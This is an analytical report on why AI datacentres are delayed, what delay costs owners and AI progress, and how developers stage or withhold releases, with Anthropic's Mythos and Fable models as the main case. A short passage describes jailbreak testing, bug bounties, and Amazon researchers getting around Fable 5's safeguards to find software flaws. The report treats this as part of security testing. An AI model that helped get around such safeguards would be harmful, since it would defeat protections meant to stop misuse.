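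On 27 April Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed Bloom Energy fuel cells instead. These would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a tenth of the limits requested for the turbines. The campus still depended on a planned 17-mile gas pipeline, which would cost about $60 million.

The pipeline company, Transwestern, had signed a contract to deliver gas by 15 August 2026 and applied to FERC in January for expedited approval. In March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April FERC staff objected that the application lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern missed the May deadline to fix this, so FERC opened a full review and asked for routes that would avoid state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that there was no workable alternative. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast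 for first power from 2027 to 2029.

State Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused the route again on 15 July. She wrote that it would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" and place an extreme burden on the state's water, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). A month later Transwestern moved the pipeline's opening to 1 February 2027.

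Her refusal may not be final. In *PennEast v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company with a federal pipeline certificate can use the courts to take a route across state land. FERC's decision is therefore crucial, and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, is challenging the review behind it. In October, Torrez argued that FERC should not have ignored the datacentre's environmental effects, because the pipeline's only purpose is to serve it (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). If he wins, FERC may have to prepare a longer environmental study.

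The fuel cells also needed a new air permit. The state Supreme Court paused the permit case while it considered an environmental group's challenge, and refused to let even part of the case resume (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*). On 17 September the court rejected the challenge and lifted the pause (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). A month later the developers revised the design again in response to the environment department's questions. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* estimates that the change would avoid more than 3 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

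In October the developers had still not started building the power plant because they were waiting for the permit, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). In November they joined the state in asking to postpone the permit hearing, the first time the developers themselves had sought a delay, according to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). Some of the campus's buildings were already up but had no power.

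Oracle may be able to start running its datacentre without the pipeline. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle is considering trucking in compressed gas. Oracle already does this at a site near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. But the pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day. If a truck holds around 400,000 cubic feet, matching the pipeline's full capacity would take about 1,000 deliveries a day, so trucks could probably supply only a small first phase.

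Oracle looks very unlikely to deliver the capacity it promised for the first half of 2027, since the campus still needs the air permit, the gas and a finished power plant. The 2029 forecast predates the trucking idea, so a small part of the campus could open sooner. Some of the delay has clearly reduced pollution, because the permit dispute pushed the developers towards cleaner equipment. The pipeline dispute has kept the pipeline off state land, but so far it has added time without making the campus cleaner.

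### What a year's delay costs the owner

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out why companies are eager to avoid delays. It covers a hypothetical 100 MW datacentre with Nvidia's GB200 chips in each of ten countries. For each datacentre, the model adds up revenue over 12 years and subtracts the cost of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes. It then adds the value of the business at the end of that period, set at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

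The model assumes that each chip earns $10 an hour, that customers use 70% of the capacity, and that the owner pays for the site without borrowing. An American site is then worth about $10 billion over its life. Delays and higher costs reduce that value:

| Change | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| 1-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
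| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |

A site at full capacity brings in nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The owner loses much less than that because the site still runs for its full 12 years. The owner receives the revenue later but also pays for the chips later, since they usually arrive near the end of construction. The loss is about the same as from delaying $10 billion by one year at a discount rate of just under 6%. The owner would lose more if it had already bought the chips and they sat in a warehouse.

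The figures are less precise than they look. The first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million, and the six after that $334 million. This unevenness probably comes from how the model is built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that the model's trends matter more than any single number.

The price of electricity matters less than speed because electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model's standard case. This explains why Oracle might pay four times the normal price for gas. Doubling the gas price costs the 100 MW site $20 million if the site uses gas until it can join the grid. If the loss rises in proportion to the price increase, quadrupling the price would cost about $60 million, far less than a year's delay.

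The model's ranking of countries by site value mostly follows construction times. The assumed time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first, with a site worth 3.5% more than an American one, and Germany ranks last. An extra year of delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. The Emirates' lead does not account for the war in Iran, and a long conflict would drop the country to sixth.

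These times start only once a project has its main permits and a settled source of power, so Project Jupiter's has not started yet. The American figure is also for a state with favourable rules, such as Texas. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how long projects take where permits are the main obstacle.

The $543 million is the owner's loss, and the loss to society could be much larger or smaller. For example, when a state ends a tax incentive, the owner loses $338 million, but the state collects more tax. If one datacentre opens late, its customers may rent chips from a competitor, which earns money that the late site would have earned.

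If the whole industry is late, customers can't all go elsewhere, and the price of compute is likely to rise. In the model, 5% more revenue makes a site about 8.5% more valuable, so a lasting price rise of just over 3% would compensate an owner for a one-year delay. Its customers would pay more and wait longer. The model leaves out pollution, the dangers of more capable AI, and anything users gain beyond the price they pay, such as extra years of life from a better treatment. A government therefore can't use it to judge whether a delay is worthwhile.

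### How much of 2026's capacity is late

The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50% of the datacentre capacity due in 2026 would be late. It expected about 12 GW to open in the United States that year but found only about 5 GW under construction. Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an April article about American dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. Within days, other outlets reported that half of all datacentres had been cancelled.

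In a rebuttal published in June, Knuhtsen and colleagues used satellite images to check construction and concluded that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. They also argue that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, Cloudburst, a developer in Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus but planned to open only 50 MW of it that year. Counting the whole campus as late overstates the delay by a factor of 24. SemiAnalysis says that over six months its forecast for 2026 changed by only about 1% for datacentres that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent.

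The two firms disagree partly because they measure lateness from different dates. Sightline's estimate depends heavily on the dates developers announce, while SemiAnalysis replaces dates it considers unrealistic with its own. A project can therefore open two years after its announced date without changing the SemiAnalysis forecast. The SemiAnalysis method is better for estimating how much compute will be available, if its dates are right.

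Outsiders can't easily check those dates without buying the detailed data that SemiAnalysis sells to the industry. As evidence of its accuracy, the firm says it correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running at the end of 2026, but in June it could only compare that prediction with CoreWeave's own guidance. SemiAnalysis's satellite images are strong evidence that Sightline missed many construction sites, but weaker evidence of when those sites will have power, since Project Jupiter's buildings would also look well advanced from above.

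## How missing computing power slows AI progress

When datacentres open late, developers can still use their existing chips and look for algorithms that need fewer chips. How much progress they lose depends on the size of the shortage relative to their total compute, and on what they cut in response.

### What developers use compute for

Developers use compute mainly to train new models on large amounts of data, run research experiments and serve finished models to users, which is called inference. Experiments are usually smaller, and researchers use them to find out which algorithms and data work best before they commit to a full training run.

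AI research now also needs computing power for inference, because developers use their own models to write code and run experiments. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that more computing power therefore lets developers use more AI models as researchers, as well as run more experiments at once.

Developers don't usually publish how they divide their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that they should, and give an invented example disclosure. The company in the example uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable, including training and experiments, and 19% to serve customers. The rest goes to misuse checks and other research, or sits idle.

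Suppose this company gets 10% less compute than it planned. Taking the whole cut from customers would remove more than half of the compute that serves them, while taking it from capability research would remove only about a sixth of the compute used there. Customers also bring in revenue and can switch to a competitor, so the company has good reason to protect their share.

When computing power for research is short, AI developers probably cut experiments before training runs. A smaller training run may produce a model no better than the last one, but a research team can drop its least promising experiments and keep the rest. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that developers could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share. They would then have to run fewer or smaller experiments.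 The next model might still arrive on time, but researchers would have found fewer improvements for the models after it.

### From missing capacity to lost months

Suppose compute grows by a factor g each year and a share f of it is missing. The developer has only 1 − f times the compute it planned, so it reaches the planned level once that amount has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − f). This takes:

**delay in months = 12 × (−ln(1 − f)) / ln g**

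Here ln is the natural logarithm. Faster growth shortens the delay, because the developer makes up the same gap sooner.

| Share of compute missing | Delay if compute doubles every year | Delay if compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.1 months | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 25% | 5.0 months | 3.1 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 7.6 months |

The first row matches SemiAnalysis's estimate that local moratoriums would delay 2.3 GW, about 6% of the 38 GW due to open in the United States in 2027. But the row overstates the loss, because the 38 GW is one year's additions and developers keep using their older datacentres. If compute doubles in a year, half of the compute at the end of the year is new, so 6% of the additions is 3% of the total. If compute triples, two-thirds is new and the missing share is 4%. The delay is about half a month in both cases.

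The same method gives a rough upper limit on the delay from the pauses that candidates promised before the November elections. If all 30 GW at stake were missing at the end of 2028, out of the 62.2 GW forecast for that year, American compute would be four to five months behind. The true delay should be much shorter, since the pauses will not affect all of that capacity.

These figures are averages, and a shortage can affect one developer much more than the rest. OpenAI was counting on Project Jupiter for up to 2.45 GW, more than SemiAnalysis's estimate of the total capacity affected by moratoriums. A developer that lost a quarter of its compute would be three to five months behind unless it could rent chips elsewhere.

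### From compute to capability

A month's delay in compute delays AI progress by a month only if everything else that improves AI also has to wait for compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which everything else does have to wait. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that this time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

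In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, and compute is the only thing that limits how many they can run. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, it follows that:

**growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute**

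The constant c comes from past data. If the growth rate of compute halves, for example from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive. The test also covers only training compute, so it doesn't address the more doubtful assumption that better algorithms have to wait for experiments.

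They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years, because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown begins.

### If compute stopped growing altogether

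AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, including full automation of coding. A company reaches the coding milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

A member of the project used the model to estimate what would happen if compute stopped growing. The estimate appeared around March 2026 as an informal reply in an online discussion of Senator Sanders's plan for a national pause on new datacentres. It used an unreleased version of the model and Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates for the uncertain quantities.

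| Compute for training and experiments | Full automation of coding | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops growing at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Stops growing at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. In these scenarios, developers keep all their existing chips, but their total compute never increases.

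The nine-year delay in the second row may look surprisingly long. A simplified version of the calculation shows where it comes from:

1. Compute for experiments was growing about threefold a year, and human research labour about twofold. The project expected these rates to drop to about 2 and 1.5 by 2030.
2. Interviews and surveys suggested that ten times as much compute for experiments increases research effort about 2.5-fold. At the growth rates in step 1, compute multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 each year.
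3. Extra labour helps less. A hundred times as much of it increases research effort perhaps threefold, so growth in labour multiplies research effort by only 1.1 to 1.2 each year.
4. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Without more compute, research effort grows at only 30% of its normal rate.
5. Algorithmic progress slows down gradually, because on the day after the freeze researchers can still run as many experiments as they did the day before. Over the first 12 years, algorithms improve at about half their normal speed on average.
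6. Growth in training compute had supplied roughly half of all progress, and this half disappears. The other half, from algorithms, runs at half speed, so AI as a whole improves at about a quarter of its normal speed.

At a quarter of the speed, the three years of progress from 2027 to 2030 take 12 years and end in 2039.

This version leaves out AI's contribution to research. AIs doing research would make up for some of the lost growth, but they would also have more ideas than they could test. In the full model, adding coding labour alone can increase research effort at most 15-fold. The project member thought these effects roughly cancelled out.

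The date of the freeze matters so much for two reasons. First, by 2029 developers' compute would have grown for two more years at two to three times a year, so they would have four to nine times as much. Second, only 1.2 years of normal progress would remain before coding was fully automated. Because a freeze slows algorithmic progress gradually, most of that remaining progress would happen before the slowdown took full effect. The 1.2 years of progress would take about 2.2 years, less than twice as long as normal, whereas the progress remaining after the earlier freeze would take four times as long as normal.

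### How newer forecasts change the delay

The calculation's starting point was soon out of date. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

A much bigger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

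Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speedup. On that basis, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

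If they are right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come months before full automation of coding rather than three years before it, making it more like the 2029 freeze in the March calculation. That freeze stretched 1.2 years of normal progress to 2.2 years. If ten months of normal progress remained at the start of 2027 and stretched in the same proportion, they would take about 18 months, a delay of eight months instead of nine years.

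A ban on new datacentres would have even less effect on this milestone, because most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction. A ban passed that year would mostly reduce compute from 2028 onwards, possibly after the superhuman AI researcher had arrived. It could still slow progress after that. In the March calculation, even the later freeze tripled the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence.

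The November forecasts could easily be wrong. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of its reasoning. The AI Futures Model also did badly, since the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% in its most aggressive version. This is also a reason to doubt its estimates for a freeze.

Other forecasts leave much more time for a compute shortage to slow AI progress. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions and predicted almost complete automation of AI research in late 2032. If that date is more accurate, a freeze in 2027 could still delay AI progress by years.

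### Why larger datacentres may slow growth

Even without any moratoriums, compute may grow more slowly as projects become larger. Epoch AI made this argument in 2025, based on lead time, which it defines as the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model:

| What the developer needs to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
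| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a datacentre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large datacentre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI expected investors to build in stages and check whether each stage made money before paying for the next, so they would wait longer between stages as the projects grew. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push this back to around 2035.

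Investors have been much less cautious than Epoch AI expected. It cited the disbelief that met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024 as a sign of their limits. By September 2026, the industry as a whole was planning to invest more than that over five years. Compute has also kept growing fast. It roughly tripled each year, as implied by Epoch AI's figures for the most powerful sites of mid-2024 and 2026, although one site's growth is only a rough guide to the total.

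Earlier predictions of a slowdown were also premature. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned a few years earlier that high costs and a limited chip supply would soon slow the growth of compute, and might already be slowing it.

The argument about construction times has held up better, as the delays to Project Jupiter show, but some projects are much quicker. Epoch AI itself notes that xAI built its first Memphis datacentre in 122 days, and accepts that lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money to build.

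Lead times matter less if investors fund several stages at once, as many now do, because a late datacentre then delays its own compute but not the decision to build the next one. If investors became cautious again and waited to see whether one datacentre paid off before funding the next, a delay at one site could also delay the sites after it.

### Can better algorithms replace missing chips?

Koopman and Frazier oppose a national moratorium in *The problem with pausing data centers* because "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." This overstates the effect, since developers would keep their existing chips and could find ways to get more out of them. Some people who want AI to slow down worry instead that better algorithms will make limits on datacentres almost useless.

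Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient every year, so a developer needs less than a third of the compute to train an equally capable model a year later. If this continued regardless of chip supply, developers would make up for a shortage much faster. With compute tripling every year, a 6% shortage would delay capability by about 0.3 months instead of 0.7.

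METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that AI progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. According to 凤凰网, METR looked at training compute, hiring, data and algorithms, and concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration. This doesn't fit well with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress can't speed up unless compute growth does. They warn that their model would stop working if AI researchers could drive software progress by themselves. However, AI researchers also need compute, and Anthropic removed the detailed evidence for METR's conclusion from the public version of the assessment.

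The main reply to the objection is that researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. Some improvements work in small models but not in large ones, so a team with few chips may not be able to tell which are worth using. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this argument with a standard formula from economics. With equal weight on compute and labour, the pace of research is:

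**R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

K is the compute for experiments and L is the research labour, human or AI, both relative to today's level. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, even an unlimited amount of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software improve only about 30 times as fast as today.

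The formula also implies that a shortage could become more harmful as AI takes over research. Halving the compute for experiments today would slow research by about 30%. With unlimited AI researchers, it would slow research by 50%, because experiments would be the only limit on progress. Even with that shortage, research would be about 15 times as fast as it is now. All these figures depend on ρ, and Epoch AI, quoted by Forethought, knew of no good estimate of it.

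Researchers also need compute to use a better algorithm, because they usually have to train a model with it first. A later calculation with a modified AI Futures Model took this into account and compared a developer whose research compute stops growing with one that also loses 90% of it. The second developer's progress towards superintelligence was about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Since the slowdown was less than tenfold, better algorithms made up for part of the loss, but far from all of it.

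Some improvements need little compute. Programmers can write better tools for a finished model, such as ones that help it check its own work, and test them without training a new model. Researchers can also make existing models cheaper to run. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project expects this to continue even if a law made developers use all their compute to serve customers. So during a shortage, users could still get more out of existing models while they waited for a more capable one.

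## Developers who hold back or stage a release

After training a model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough to release, to whom, and with what restrictions. This can take months, during which the developer's own staff can use the model but most other people can't.

### From a finished model to a public one

Developers first test what harm a model could help someone cause. Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 model on hacking tasks and on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The second skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Some laws require such tests, though developers also run them voluntarily.

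Developers then build safeguards. They train the model to decline dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor for misuse and stop the model from answering. Outsiders then look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting the model that get around its safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic built its public model Fable 5 from the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but gave it stronger safeguards. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours testing these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window".

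Much of this work can happen at the same time. A developer can test unfinished versions of a model for dangerous abilities while other staff build the classifiers. It can also try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, a plan Anthropic set out in *Project Glasswing* (2026). But outsiders can't test safeguards until the developer has built them, and if the testers find a serious jailbreak, the developer has to fix it and test again.

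Safeguards were probably the main constraint on the release of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. Compute also limited the release. Anthropic initially included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, because it did not know whether it could serve everyone who wanted to use the model.

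### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the full model had become much less effective in August, when two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of it.

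OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. In between, it worked on safeguards and had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. Some members of the public were using the model before the announcement, because Microsoft had built it into its Bing search engine in February.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Before any wider release, it also wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

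Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. A week before the public release, Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who had access |
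|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations, once each met the security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and existing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls | No customers for either new model |
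| 26 June | The government approved some use of Mythos 5 | Some American organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public |

The public waited 63 days after the announcement on 7 April for the release of Fable 5, and 85 days for lasting access. The full hold was longer, since some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Fortune (2026) had revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak.

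Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Mythos 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more so, and it and Fable 5 each cost less than half as much to use. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) suggested that Mythos Preview might be too expensive to be worth using for most other work, so some potential customers might not have bought it even if it had been on general sale.

The government forced the suspension in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models, including the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws.

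Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. If so, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers. The suspension did lead to a new classifier that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic still restricts *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the version of its model with fewer safeguards. Security teams and life scientists have to apply for access, while the public can use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2.

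### What defenders gained

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and often depend on volunteers. Far fewer flaws had reached the end of the process than the beginning:

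| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview as serious | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched (fixed) | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported before experts had checked them. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a broader count of 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects. Maintainers had patched 97 of those flaws.

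Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Even if all 75 patches came after 7 April, maintainers patching at that rate would need more than ten months to fix the 530 reported flaws. Anthropic expected patching to speed up, since many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public.

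Patching was therefore the bottleneck in open-source software, and a model that was better at finding flaws could do little to speed it up. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. They patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already available to the public.

Most of these benefits came from giving defenders the model, which Anthropic could also have done by releasing it to everyone. Holding the model back gave defenders time to use it before attackers could, and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards block hacking tasks, so the defenders' head start continued after its release. It lasts until attackers can break those safeguards or get an equally capable model elsewhere.

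### The rush to patch

Finding flaws faster than people can safely fix them also causes harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 that became known as "Black October". One affected PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world.

The next month, a string of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA). The government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused it.

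The outage most clearly connected to AI was at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" after staff patched the PHP flaws, which AI had helped to find. Experts suspect that patching played a part in other outages. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One security executive said that companies often install emergency patches on core systems within hours, without full testing.

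The outages illustrate why a head start is valuable. A team rushing to patch a system before attackers exploit it may break the system, and several weeks' notice would give it time to test the patch properly. The outages don't prove that Anthropic ended its hold too soon, since they came five months after Fable 5's release and nobody has tied them to that model.

Defenders can also use the time better by choosing which flaws to fix first. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%.

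### What other users lost

During the hold, excluded users could still use the next-best public models, so they lost only the extra benefit of Mythos Preview. That benefit was probably large for some jobs. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to update a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which Anthropic says would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic does not give a comparison with the older Claude models that Stripe could already use, which would be fairer.

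A 63-day hold is also long compared with the time before a better model arrives. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates the release of Fable 5.1 to about 1 September. If Anthropic had released a comparable model on 7 April, the public could have used it for 147 days before Fable 5.1 replaced it. Leaving aside the June suspension, the public had 84 days, 43% fewer. This assumes that the hold did not delay Fable 5.1. Firms also started learning to use the model nine weeks later, so they may get less out of its successors at first.

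For some users, the hold partly continued after 9 June. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it initially applied to most requests about biology or chemistry, so a biologist could pay for Fable 5 and get most answers from Opus 4.8. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times as fast. The company planned to give some outside biomedical researchers access within weeks.

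Businesses with strict privacy rules faced another barrier because Anthropic required them to let it keep their data for 30 days to help detect attacks. They could opt out of this with older models, an option that regulated industries need, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

The partners also gained an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, could use Mythos Preview while smaller rivals outside the programme could not. Tech Jacks Solutions asks who governs a coalition whose members compete with each other. Fixes to open-source software protect everyone who installs them, including companies without access, but they don't help a small security firm that has lost customers to a partner.

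### How long a hold can work

Withholding a model protects people only while attackers can't get something similar elsewhere. Open-weight models are the clearest limit on this protection. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

Raschka measures how far open-weight models are behind closed ones by counting the days from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score to the publication of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days, or about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap at four months in May.

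These figures understate how long a developer can keep a capability to itself, because they count only from the day a closed model becomes public. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which was roughly as capable, 63 days before Fable 5. The gap between that announcement and Ergo was almost eight months.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see.

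The gap in hacking ability is more relevant to Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That would be mid-March to mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This suggests that the defenders' head start was closer to half a year than to the 63 days of the public hold, though it doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

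Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes too far in arguing that open-weight progress has made the debate about withholding models moot. Half a year is enough to patch many serious flaws if maintainers have the staff, but not to secure all of the world's critical software, which Anthropic said might take years. Patching also doesn't protect people who are slow to update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that an open-weight model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

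Open-weight developers can also stage their releases. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those 12 days, Moonshot could still have changed the safeguards or cut off access, as Anthropic did in June. It can do neither for weights that people have already downloaded. The UK institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", in a report quoted by The Decoder.

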